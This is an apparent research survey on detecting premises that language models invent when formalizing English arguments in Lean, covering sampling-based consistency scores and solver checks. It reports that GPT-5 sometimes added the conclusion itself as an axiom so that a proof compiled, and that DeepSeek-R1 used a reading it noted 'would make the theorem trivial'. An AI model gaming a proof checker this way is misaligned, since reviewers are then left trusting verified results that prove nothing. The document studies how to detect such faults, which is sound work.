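They attribute the drop to the first stage, which often translated the same English sentence differently. In one passage, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about some person in one run and about every person in another. The statement about every person is much stronger, so a conclusion may be provable in one run but not the other, even if the second stage works perfectly both times.

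A detector that flags every disagreement between samples would also flag this sentence. The flag would be useful, because "some" and "all" cannot both be right, but the error is a mistranslation of a premise that has a source in the text. Anyone who counts such flags as invented premises will overestimate how often the model invents them.

Comparing only the models' final answers takes much less work than comparing axioms, but it doesn't work well because a model's answer can differ from what its Lean file proves. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, models often reported that a text implied or contradicted a claim when the solver, run on their own formalization, returned "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% for Qwen without invalid inputs). Conversely, a model may answer "Uncertain" even though its file contains a complete proof from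 an invented axiom.

### Two ways to fail on the Tokyo medals

GPT-5 did exactly that on the passage about the Tokyo medals, which is Case 177 in the experiments. A proof there needs a bridging rule from winning the most medals in Tokyo to winning the most at the Olympic games held there. The two models translated the premise and the conclusion differently:

```lean
-- GPT-5
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
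theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics

-- DeepSeek-R1
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

GPT-5's translation is faithful because it distinguishes the place from the event, but this left the second stage without a rule connecting them. The second stage could have added that rule, which a charitable reader would accept, but instead it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, yet GPT-5 still answered "Uncertain". Kim and colleagues interpret this answer as an acknowledgment that the axiom was illegitimate.

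DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. The proof was a single step, the second stage did not need to change anything, and the model answered "True".

FOLIO labels the conclusion true, so a benchmark that scores only answers would count DeepSeek-R1 as right and GPT-5 as wrong. Comparing the two stages exposes GPT-5's extra axiom but misses DeepSeek-R1's unfaithful premise, because that premise appears in both of its stages.

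Kim and colleagues call outputs like DeepSeek-R1's "internally consistent", meaning that the two stages of one run agree. They agree because the second stage copies the first stage's axioms, so comparing the stages misses the invented premise. Comparing samples could still catch it, because another run starts again from the English text and might keep the place and the event apart. The two samples would then disagree even though the stages agree within each of them. Conversely, if GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom in every run, comparing the stages would catch it each time, but comparing the samples would show perfect agreement.

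The paper doesn't report whether DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations recur from run to run. The sentence about discounts shows that some errors do change between runs. A reading that makes the theorem easy to prove might be more persistent, because it offers the same advantage in every run. Kim and colleagues didn't run a sampling detector on any of this material, so the detector's value here is an inference from how the runs varied.

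### Errors that the judge missed

The count of 107 comes from comparing files, but the breakdown by type and the low number of unfaithful answers in single-pass generation both depend on a model's judgment. To test the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, Kim and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen cases by hand. It had missed 6 errors and had flagged some formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones, even though its prompt listed common equivalences. They don't say how many of the 50 cases contained an error, so the miss rate can't be calculated.

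The judge missed some serious cases, including DeepSeek-R1's premise about the medals. In another FOLIO problem, the conclusion concerns "a design by Max", and the judge accepted DeepSeek-R1's translation of this as a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on that problem ended at "Uncertain", but it answered "True", and the correct label was "False".

The reference material has faults too. For FOLIO, the human check relied on the dataset's own logical formulas, which *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) has since re-verified and corrected. Kim and colleagues themselves found eight faulty problems from three stories. In one story, the premises include both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. A faithful translation of that story contains a contradiction, so a model can prove anything from it without inventing a premise.

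*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations without a model judge. It uses grammar software to derive possible logical readings of an English sentence, and a solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the software can't handle the sentence, the system gives no verdict. On the cases it did decide, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and models acting as judges did substantially worse. Part of that advantage comes from skipping hard sentences.

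### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-stage experiment with GPT-5's successors. The available measurements concern related faults. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote formal statements for 626 problems that each have a single correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement must be wrong. This happened on 11 problems, or 1.8%, when the results of two small provers were combined. The true share of unfaithful statements could be much higher, because the test misses faults that leave only one answer provable and faults for which the provers fail to find a second proof.

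*Lean-GAP* (2026) used the same two models as Kim and colleagues, but on graduate algebra. Its automatic checks look for empty statements, such as a theorem whose conclusion is `True` or a definition that makes its central concept true of everything. The checks flagged 1.9% of GPT-5's output and 4.6% of DeepSeek-R1's. A statement can pass them all and still contain an invented hypothesis, so these figures also cover only part of the problem.

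*Beyond Compilation* (2026), which covers the newest models, tests whether Lean translations of 227 university-level statements are faithful. For every system, fewer translations passed as faithful than compiled, and the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was widest for an agent with access to tools, whose translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed as faithful for only 57.7%. But when GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54, and a review classified only 4 of these as translation errors. In nine pairs, the two translations received different grades even though a Lean proof showed they were equivalent. For models this strong, an unfaithfulness rate from a model judge may mostly reflect the judge's mistakes.

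None of these three studies counts invented axioms. *Know Your Limits* describes some in its legal texts, where models added assumptions about harm, or about duties that outlast an agreement, without support in the source. It also describes the errors in its pipeline as recurring and not random, but this refers to kinds of error across many texts. A model can make the same kind of mistake in every text without repeating the same false premise in every sample of one problem.

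Newer counts of invented premises are probably scarce because the usual tests prevent models from adding them. The Lean prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, forbids added axioms or assumptions, and the platform restores the original theorem statement before checking the proof. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) likewise fixes the target theorem for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. These precautions make the scores more trustworthy, but a model that tries to add a premise fails the problem and gets the same score as one that made an honest mistake.

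## Scoring a premise by how many samples support it

GPT-5's invented axioms usually appeared in only some runs, so comparing several runs could expose them. Researchers have automated this kind of comparison for ordinary prose since 2023, and two of their methods provide most of what a version for proofs needs.

### How the comparison works on prose

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, looked for false sentences in a model's output without using its internal probabilities or an outside source. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about a person, then drew 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.0. They assumed that a model that has learned about a person will give much the same facts each time, while invented details will differ between samples. In their best variant, a language model reads one sample at a time and answers whether it supports a given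 sentence of the original passage. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all N samples:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

A score near 1 means that hardly any sample supports the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues labelled 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 73% contained something false. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all possible thresholds. Random flagging would score 73 out of 100, the best method using GPT-3's own probabilities scored 87.5, and the support question scored 93.4. On a harder task, which left out the passages that were pure invention and counted only serious errors, random flagging scored 29.7 and the support question scored 53.2. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

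Another of their variants did almost as well (92.5) by using a small classifier to measure whether the samples contradict the sentence, ignoring the classifier's "neutral" verdict. That works for biographies, because an invented birthplace usually conflicts with the birthplace in another sample. It would probably work badly for premises, because a sample that leaves out the rule that nice things are red doesn't contradict it. A detector for premises should therefore check whether the other samples support a premise, and count a sample that doesn't mention the premise as not supporting it.

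Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with the problem that a model can give the same answer in different words. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers, and it is zero if one answer has all of it. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, but grouping the two that mean Paris gives 0.33. Semantic entropy is the entropy after grouping:

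SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A classifier does the grouping, and on 300 hand-labelled examples it was right 92.7% of the time for one dataset and 95.5% for the other.

Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the open model OPT. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a given passage. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues repeated the test on 30 combinations of models and tasks in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The average AUROC was 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy without grouping.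 They also introduced a discrete version that replaces p(c) with the share of samples in each group. It performs about as well and needs only the model's text.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, because a false premise that appears in every sample looks the same as a well-founded one.

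### Answers, whole proofs or single premises

Comparing final answers is the simplest way to apply this to proofs, but samples can reach the same answer for different reasons. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which city is home to a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of a model's four outputs answered New York, but their reasoning named different companies, and the answer was wrong.

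On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56 when applied to the answers of five models that write out their reasoning. SINdex, a later variant that also considers how similar the answers within a group are, reached 0.74 to 0.78. The good results from 2023 and 2024 therefore depend on details of the method and don't necessarily carry over to newer models.

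Comparing the full reasoning instead of the answers gave a poor AUROC of 0.58 to 0.66. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to extract only the steps that lead to the answer. Comparing those steps gave 0.75 to 0.80, slightly better than comparing answers with SINdex. The extraction removes the many false starts in the reasoning that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Proof scripts have a similar problem, since two scripts can use different tactics but the same premises.

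One could also compare whole formalizations. *Semantic Uncertainty* groups answers by meaning, and *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) does much the same with formal translations of policy rules, using entropy to sort them. But a reviewer can't tell from a file's high entropy which premise caused the disagreement, so they would still have to read every axiom in the file.

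Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. They split 21 biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false, and scored each claim separately. Premises are easier to separate than claims in a paragraph because Lean already records each one as a distinct formula.

### A support score for premises

The procedure below combines these ideas with standard tools from logic. No published study seems to have tested how well it detects invented premises, so it is best read as a proposal.

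1. Take the proof to be checked and draw k further samples from the same model with the same prompt.
2. List the premises in each file, including hypotheses of the theorem and assumptions inside definitions.
3. Rename the predicates so that the same concept has the same name in every file.
4. Discard any further sample whose premises contradict each other.
5. For each premise p of the original proof, use a solver to test whether the premises of each remaining sample entail p.
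6. Divide the number of samples that entail p by the number of samples remaining. This is the support score of p.
7. Flag p if its score is below a chosen threshold.

The original file doesn't count toward the score, because it always supports its own premises.

Each sample should normally start again from the English text. If every sample starts from the same formal statement, the premises in that statement appear in every file and score 1.0, even any that the model invented. DeepSeek-R1's unfaithful premise about the Tokyo medals, for example, would score 1.0. A fixed statement is still useful for finding premises that the model adds during the proof, but a program can find those without further samples by comparing two files, as Kim and colleagues did.

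The screening rule in *MathlibLemma* (2026), a system that writes and proves missing library lemmas, is a good starting point for listing a proof's premises. It rejects `sorry` and new declarations made with `axiom`, `constant` or `opaque`, all of which can add something unproved, but it allows helper lemmas with complete proofs. A support score would collect the rejected declarations and add the theorem's hypotheses. It can leave out Mathlib lemmas, which are already proved. A definition made for the problem needs to be translated into ordinary premises. For example, defining "red" as "nice" amounts to two rules, that nice things are red and that red things are nice.

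Samples need to use the same names before their premises can be compared. If one sample writes `Red` and another `IsRed`, a solver will treat these as unrelated. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) includes the same list of declarations for the domain's concepts in every prompt, so that all the formulas share a vocabulary. But a vocabulary can force a particular reading. If it has a predicate for winning the most medals at an event but none for winning the most in a city, every sample has to mistranslate the sentence about Tokyo in the same way.

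Matching the names afterwards has a similar risk. GPT-5 used `WonMostMedalsInLocation` for that sentence and DeepSeek-R1 used `wonMostMedals`. If the matching program treats these as one predicate, it hides the error that the comparison should reveal. *SymDiag* (2026), a tool that diagnoses errors in a model's reasoning, checks that predicates have the right number and types of arguments before any comparison. That catches cruder mistakes, but these two predicates both take a country and one other argument. Someone should read the list of matched names, which is much shorter than the files.

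An SMT solver is a program that searches for an interpretation that makes a set of formulas true. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) uses one to test whether two formulas are equivalent, by searching for an interpretation in which one is true and the other is false. The support score only requires testing whether a sample's premises entail p, the premise being scored, so the solver searches for an interpretation in which all of the sample's premises are true and p is false. If none exists, the sample entails p.

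The test should use all of a sample's premises together, because a premise in one sample may follow only from several premises in another. For example, *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that two of 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines were redundant only in combination with the requirements around them.

A one-way test also counts support for less specific premises more fairly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where a model was asked when a television service launched and sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". Their method put these answers in different groups and raised a false alarm. With one-way entailment, samples that give the full date also support the year, but samples that give only the year don't support the full date, which is reasonable because the full date is a stronger claim. *Safe Autoformalization*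 (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses the same relation to arrange candidate translations by logical strength.

A premise can be too weak and still get full support, and the score can't flag a premise that the original file leaves out. Running the test in the other direction helps detect omissions. If all the other samples share a premise that the original file doesn't entail, the original has probably left something out.

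### The cat file with five more samples

In the cat file from the first section, the text supplies `T1` (the cat is blue) and `R1` (blue things are nice), and the model invents `R2` (nice things are red). Suppose the model produces five more samples. All five contain `T1`. Four contain `R1` as before, and Sample 3 states it as its contrapositive, "whatever is not nice is not blue". Only Sample 4 contains `R2`. The scores are:

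| Premise | Matching text | Testing entailment |
|---|---|---|
| `T1`: the cat is blue | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `R1`: blue things are nice | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| `R2`: nice things are red | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Matching text costs `R1` a point of support because Sample 3 words it differently. The solver recognizes that the two versions are equivalent. This is the test of `R1` against Sample 3, in the input language that most SMT solvers use:

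```lisp
(declare-sort Obj 0)
(declare-const Cat Obj)
(declare-fun Blue (Obj) Bool)
(declare-fun Nice (Obj) Bool)

; the premises of Sample 3
(assert (Blue Cat))
(assert (forall ((x Obj)) (=> (not (Nice x)) (not (Blue x)))))

; the negation of R1
(assert (not (forall ((x Obj)) (=> (Blue x) (Nice x)))))

(check-sat)   ; unsat
```

The last assertion requires something that is blue but not nice. Sample 3 rules this out, so the solver returns `unsat`, which means that no such situation exists. Sample 3 therefore supports `R1`.

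By the same test, however, Sample 1 doesn't support `R2`. In a world that contains nothing but one cat, which is blue and nice but not red, both premises of Sample 1 are true and `R2` is false.

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only `R2`. It does the same if the original file contains the rule as a hypothesis, which an axiom audit would miss. If the file instead defines "red" as "nice", the rule that nice things are red scores 0.2 and the rule that red things are nice scores 0, so the detector flags both.

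Discrete semantic entropy is less specific. Four of the six files have equivalent premises and the other two share the invented rule, so the entropy is −(4/6 ln 4/6 + 2/6 ln 2/6), or about 0.64. Since it would be zero if all six agreed, this value is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't single out `R2`.

### When entailment misleads

A contradictory sample entails every premise, including invented ones. Suppose Sample 5 contains premises that the cat is blue and that it isn't. If we keep it in the comparison, the score of `R2` rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If we discard it, one of the four remaining samples supports `R2`, so the score is 0.25. In practice, some of GPT-5's invented axioms made the premises contradictory.

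If the source text is contradictory, like the story in which James both works and doesn't work in the lab, step 4 discards every faithful sample. The program should then report that it can't compute a score, because a score of zero would wrongly suggest that the model invented every premise.

The score also fails when the model declares the conclusion as an axiom. Suppose the question is whether the cat is nice, and the original file contains `axiom h : Nice Cat` and "proves" the theorem by citing `h`. The five other samples derive the same conclusion from `T1` and `R1`, so their premises entail `h` and it scores 1.0. This is correct in a sense, because the text does imply that the cat is nice, but the proof is circular and doesn't derive the conclusion from the text.

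GPT-5 most often invented premises that restated the conclusion. The support score can detect these when the conclusion doesn't follow from the text, because faithful samples then won't entail it. When the conclusion does follow, detecting them requires a simpler check for a single axiom that proves the theorem on its own. A person still has to review any axiom this check flags, because a text occasionally states its conclusion outright.

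Solvers can also fail to decide a query. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* reports that every query finished in under a second, but its formulas used a prepared vocabulary. Premises from advanced mathematics may not translate into a solver's language. A prover could instead try to derive p from each sample's premises in Lean, but a failed attempt doesn't show that no proof exists.

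It is safest to count samples with no verdict, such as timeouts, separately. If three samples support a premise, one doesn't and one gives no verdict, the score is between 0.6 and 0.8. Counting a timeout as a lack of support would produce false alarms mainly on complicated premises, which take reviewers longest to check.

### Disagreement without invention

Two correct proofs of a theorem can rely on different lemmas. If both lemmas come from Mathlib, the procedure ignores them. But some projects let a model assume standard theorems that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Two samples may then assume different theorems, both true and permitted, and each theorem will get little support. The support score isn't much use in such a project unless somebody lists the permitted theorems in advance.

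Samples can also differ in which parts of a text they translate. For example, some samples may leave out the text's statement that the cat is old because age has no bearing on the cat's colour. A premise that comes directly from the text could then score 0.4. The prompt can reduce these false alarms by requiring the model to translate every sentence and label each axiom with its source sentence. The labels also help a reviewer, though a model can attach a false label to an invented axiom.

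Farquhar and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because GPT-4 might write about a person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim would answer, and then drew three new answers to each question. For `R2`, the question might be "What does the text say about nice things?", and most answers would probably be "nothing". Asking questions avoids penalizing premises that a sample merely left out. But writing the questions was the main source of error in their procedure, and a question about nice things might also encourage the model to invent a rule about them.

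Ambiguity is harder to deal with. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an English sentence can have more than one faithful formal translation. For example, "The cat is blue or nice" may or may not allow the cat to be both. If some samples allow both and others don't, all of them support the looser reading, because the stricter one entails it, but only some support the stricter reading. The detector may therefore flag the stricter reading even if the writer intended it.

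The most common interpretation isn't always the right one. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) had models write many programs from the same description and grouped them by what they did on test inputs. One description asked for a program to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". An accompanying example showed that the program should do both in turn, but only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did so, while the other 90% swapped the case of the consonants only. Scoring these interpretations by how many samples support them would flag the correct one and pass the wrong one.

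Jia and colleagues fixed the description by adding the word "Additionally" to show that the second step follows the first, and every program was then correct. This suggests that false alarms in formalization can be useful too. If the flagged premises in a file all come from one sentence with two reasonable readings, rewriting that sentence may be more useful than deciding which premise is wrong. A swap between "some" and "all" from one run to the next is worth the same check, though the right one is often clear from the text.

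### Choosing the number of samples and the threshold

With five samples, the score can take only six values, and luck matters. Suppose a model includes an invented premise in 20% of its samples, each drawn independently. The chance that at least three of five further samples include it is about 6%, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss it about 6% of the time. The false-alarm rate depends on how consistently the model writes down the genuine premises:

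| Share of samples that support a genuine premise | False alarms with 5 samples | False alarms with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 68% | 76% |

More samples help as long as most of them support the genuine premise. If only 40% do, perhaps because the sentence is ambiguous or irrelevant to the proof, more samples make a false alarm more likely. In that case, improving the prompt or vocabulary helps more than drawing more samples.

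Studies of prose suggest that a few samples capture most of the benefit. Manakul and colleagues' scores for whole passages had a correlation with human ratings of 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. The best temperature is less clear. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because lower temperatures made the samples too similar and higher ones made them less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Nobody seems to have measured the best setting for premises.

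Sampling takes most of the computation. In one test by Wang and colleagues, generating five extra outputs with the original took only 40% longer than generating the original alone, because the machine produced them in parallel. Checking ten premises from the original file against five further samples requires 50 entailment tests, which is little work if each takes under a second.

### How rare inventions affect the flags

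Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if invented premises are rare. Suppose a project contains 10,000 premises, of which the model invented 50, and the detector catches 80% of the inventions. These are made-up figures, since nobody has measured them for a support score. The detector catches 40 inventions, but it also flags some of the 9,950 genuine premises:

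| False-alarm rate | Inventions flagged | Genuine premises flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | about 498 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 40 | about 50 | 45% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a reviewer would read more than 500 flagged premises to find 40 inventions. At that rate, a faithful file with ten premises has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent.

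The results on prose give little guidance here because false statements were much more common. In Manakul and colleagues' data, 73% of the sentences contained an error. If a detector caught 80% of those errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 98% of its flags would be correct. In the project above, 7% of the same detector's flags are correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

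One remedy is to score fewer genuine premises. Suppose a usage report and a list of permitted axioms filter out 8,000 genuine premises and no invented ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector then raises about 98 false alarms instead of 498, and 29% of its flags are correct. The usage report is probably the safer filter, because a premise that the proof doesn't use can't be responsible for the conclusion.

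Another remedy is to compare flagged premises with the source text. When Manakul and colleagues checked generated biographies against the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article instead of 20 samples, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. They treated this as a special case because a reliable reference often isn't available for a biography, but a formalization problem always comes with its source text. A model judge raises many false alarms when it examines every premise, so it makes sense to compute the support scores first, have the judge compare only the flagged premises with the text, and give a person any premise the judge can't trace to a sentence.

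## What tests of agreement on formal translations have found

Nobody seems to have tested a support score on invented premises, but several studies have checked whether agreement between samples predicts other errors in formal or mathematical output. The studies count different things as errors, so their results are easy to misread. Suppose a text says that the cat is blue and that blue things are nice, and asks whether the cat is nice. A model that answers "no" gives a wrong final answer. A model that translates the rule as "some blue things are nice" writes an unfaithful formula. A model that adds the rule that nice things are red invents a premise, but its final answer can still be "yes" because the proof doesn't need the extra rule.

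A study that scores only final answers would count that last file as correct. Scoring whole formulas would mark both that file and the mistranslated rule as wrong, so the error rate wouldn't show how many premises the model invented.

### Agreement between solver answers

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, had five models translate questions into programs for Z3, an SMT solver. The models were o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its smaller version Flash Lite, and newer models have since replaced all five. The questions came from FOLIO and three other datasets. Two of these, ProofWriter and ProntoQA, supply the facts and rules each question needs. The third, StrategyQA, asks yes-or-no questions about the world and supplies no premises. The team took five samples per question and compared the accuracy of the solver's answers with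 that of the models' direct answers in prose.

Formal translation improved some models' accuracy on ProofWriter, raising Flash Lite's from 41% to 75%. On FOLIO it lowered every model's accuracy, from 90% to 95% when the models answered in prose to between 50% and 73% when the solver answered. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst on the false conclusions, where the solver labelled all 42 true.

Invented premises may not be the main cause. Ganguly and colleagues describe a false conclusion as one that should make the program unsatisfiable, so a "true" verdict seems to require only that the conclusion is compatible with the premises, which is much weaker than following from them. A faithful translation of the cat problem is compatible with "the cat is red", so under this convention the solver would return "true" without any rule about red things. A program that omits a necessary premise can fail in the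 same way. Comparing answers would probably reveal few of these errors, since Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs returned "true" for 105 of the 112 conclusions.

Ganguly and colleagues left FOLIO out of their test of agreement because the models didn't formalize it reliably enough. It would have been the most useful dataset for such a test, because most of GPT-5's invented axioms in Kim and colleagues' experiments came from it. Ganguly and colleagues drew 100 programs for each of 100 questions from the other three datasets, with up to ten attempts per program. They also excluded model and dataset combinations where the solver's answers were close to guessing, so the results come from models that could already do the task fairly well.

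Their plainest measure is how often the solver gives the same answer across the programs for one question. The table compares it with agreement between prose answers and with grammar entropy, a measure of how much the form of the programs varies. The last three columns give the AUROC for predicting whether the solver's answer is wrong:

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | Solver agreement | Prose agreement | Grammar entropy |
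|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 22% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | 37% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 1% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 19% | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The only results reported for ProntoQA are how well each measure predicts whether the solver's answer matches the model's own prose answer. Solver agreement scored 0.93 at predicting this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but matching answers can both be wrong.

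Solver agreement is better than guessing in all four rows and is the steadiest of the three measures. With Flash Lite on ProofWriter, setting aside the 20% of questions with the least agreement cut the error rate from 19% to about 11%. Token probabilities were available only for DeepSeek-V3, and measures based on them scored only 0.52 to 0.70 across the four datasets. Sampling several programs therefore seems to provide information about errors that a single program's token probabilities don't.

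A solver can give the same answer for every sample even when the premises differ in each one. Ganguly and colleagues show four programs written for a StrategyQA question about whether more people are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. All four assert that Khan has more relatives and then use the solver to check whether this is possible. One adds that Khan has at least a million relatives and Caesar at most 500,000. Another sets the numbers to 16 and 1, and a third requires only that Khan has at least one. Each program is satisfiable, so the solver gives the same answer for all four.

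The dataset contains no numbers, so all of these numbers come from the model. A support score would flag the claim that Khan has exactly 16 relatives, because none of the other three programs entails it. Solver agreement does not flag the claim, because it does not compare the premises.

### Variation in the form of the programs

Grammar entropy is calculated from the programs themselves, but only from their form. The grammar of a formal language is a set of rules for building expressions. For example, one rule may allow a formula to consist of "for all x" followed by another formula. Ganguly and colleagues parse all 100 programs for a question and count how often each rule occurs. They divide each count by the number of times that kind of choice came up, which gives the rule's probability. They then compute the entropy of each kind of choice with the same formula as semantic entropy, but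 with base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. The overall score is the average of these entropies, weighted by how often each kind of choice occurs. The idea is that a model will write similar programs each time if it understands the question, and unusual or varied ones if it doesn't.

The cat file shows why this doesn't work for invented premises. Suppose a simple grammar allows three kinds of formula: a plain claim such as "the cat is blue", a "for all" statement, and an "if–then" statement. A faithful file uses the grammar rule for plain claims three times and the other two rules once each. The premise about blue things accounts for two of the plain claims, one on each side of its "if–then". If all 100 samples are identical copies of this file, the entropy is 1.37 bits, even though the samples agree completely. It rises to 1.41 if half the samples also contain the invented premise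 that nice things are red, and to 1.44 if they all do.

The grammar entropy is slightly higher when all the samples share the invented premise than when they disagree about it, because it mixes the variety within each program with the variation between programs. It also doesn't account for meaning. "Nice things are red" has the same form as "blue things are nice", so the grammar doesn't distinguish an invented rule from a given one. Entropy also rises if some samples write "if A then B" and others write the equivalent "not A, or B".

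The most impressive result, an AUROC of 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, rests on almost no errors. The error rate was 1.06%, consistent with one wrong answer in 94. With a single error, AUROC depends only on where that answer ranks, and 0.93 means it was rated more suspicious than about 86 of the 93 correct answers. A measure unrelated to correctness would score at least that high about 7% of the time, and Ganguly and colleagues tried 25 measures.

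The chance of a lucky result may be higher still. No score in their tables falls below 0.5, though a few useless measures should land slightly below it by chance. This suggests they chose the direction of each measure after seeing the results, so that either unusually high or low entropy could count as a warning. On the same dataset, grammar entropy scored only 0.54 for Flash Lite, which made far more errors and so gives a better test.

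The single error also explains the largest gain Ganguly and colleagues report from abstaining, or declining to answer the questions that look most doubtful. They combined their measures with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns how much weight to give each one, and report that abstaining on this basis cut errors by 14% to 100%. The 100% comes from o3-mini on ProofWriter, where setting aside 5% of the questions removed the one wrong answer. With only one error, they couldn't train the model on some errors and test it on others.

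The 14% gain comes from Flash Lite, also after setting aside 5% of the questions. Their tables also include a smaller gain, a 9% cut in DeepSeek-V3's errors on StrategyQA from the same combination. The results for solver agreement are less striking but a more useful guide, because three of the four are based on a reasonable number of wrong answers.

### Choosing among sampled formulas

Samples can also help choose a translation. The simplest method groups equivalent formulas and takes one from the largest group. For mathematical statements, Li and colleagues (2024) choose by symbolic equivalence and semantic consistency, and Poiroux and colleagues (2025) combine type-checking with self-consistency. A majority rule would drop an invented axiom that appears in one of six files but keep one that appears in four.

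Acar and Goldweber compared majority voting with a method that doesn't count votes. Their example is the policy "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might translate this in several ways:

- every request must use a client certificate and carry a signed token for payments;
- every request must use a client certificate and come from an approved network address;
- every request must use a client certificate;
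- every request must carry valid credentials of some kind.

The first two formulas each entail the third, which entails the fourth. A solver works out this ordering, and a language model then compares the formulas with the English policy one step at a time.

The right formula depends on its purpose. A company that wants to enforce the policy needs a formula strong enough to guarantee it. The method starts with such a formula and moves to weaker ones. At each step from a formula u to a weaker formula v, it asks the model about the situations that v allows and u doesn't, written v ∧ ¬u. For example, moving from the first formula to the third admits systems where every request has a certificate but some lack a token. If the model judges that the policy holds in all those situations, the search continues. Otherwise, it stops.

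If a customer wants to rely on the policy, the formula must not state more than the policy guarantees, so the method starts with a weak formula that the policy entails and moves to stronger ones. At each step it checks whether the policy guarantees what the stronger formula adds, written v ⇒ u. Differences between the results of the two searches show where the policy is ambiguous.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security properties at Amazon Web Services, their employer, and called a choice unsafe if it lacked the guarantee that its role required. Experts judged 20 cases:

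| Method | Unsafe | Rejected every formula |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over equivalent formulas | 25% | – |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10% | – |
| Questions about each whole formula | 25% | 30% |
| Questions about each step | 0% | – |

Universal Self-Consistency shows a language model all the samples and asks it to pick the most consistent one. The third row uses the same model as the last row, but with a single question about each formula and no ordering.

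With only 20 cases, 25% is five cases and 10% is two, so the difference between two unsafe choices and none could easily be luck. A true failure rate of up to about 14% is compatible with seeing no failures in 20 cases. The comparison within the last two rows is more informative, because the same model did much better when it had to judge only the difference between two formulas. This supports asking a judge about each flagged premise separately instead of showing it the whole file.

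On 152 further statements, a solver checked whether each method's choice was strong enough, using the result of Acar and Goldweber's search as the standard. Majority voting and Universal Self-Consistency made choices that were too weak in 22% to 24% of cases. Acar and Goldweber's method passes this check by construction, so the comparison can't show that it is better. They therefore had another language model look for suspicious choices, inspected every one it flagged, and found three unsafe. Nobody inspected the unflagged choices, so the true number may be higher.

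Acar and Goldweber also proved in Lean that their method is safe, provided the language model never accepts a step it should reject. The three unsafe choices show that the model sometimes accepts such steps. If it wrongly rejects a step, the search stops too early, so the result is less useful but still safe.

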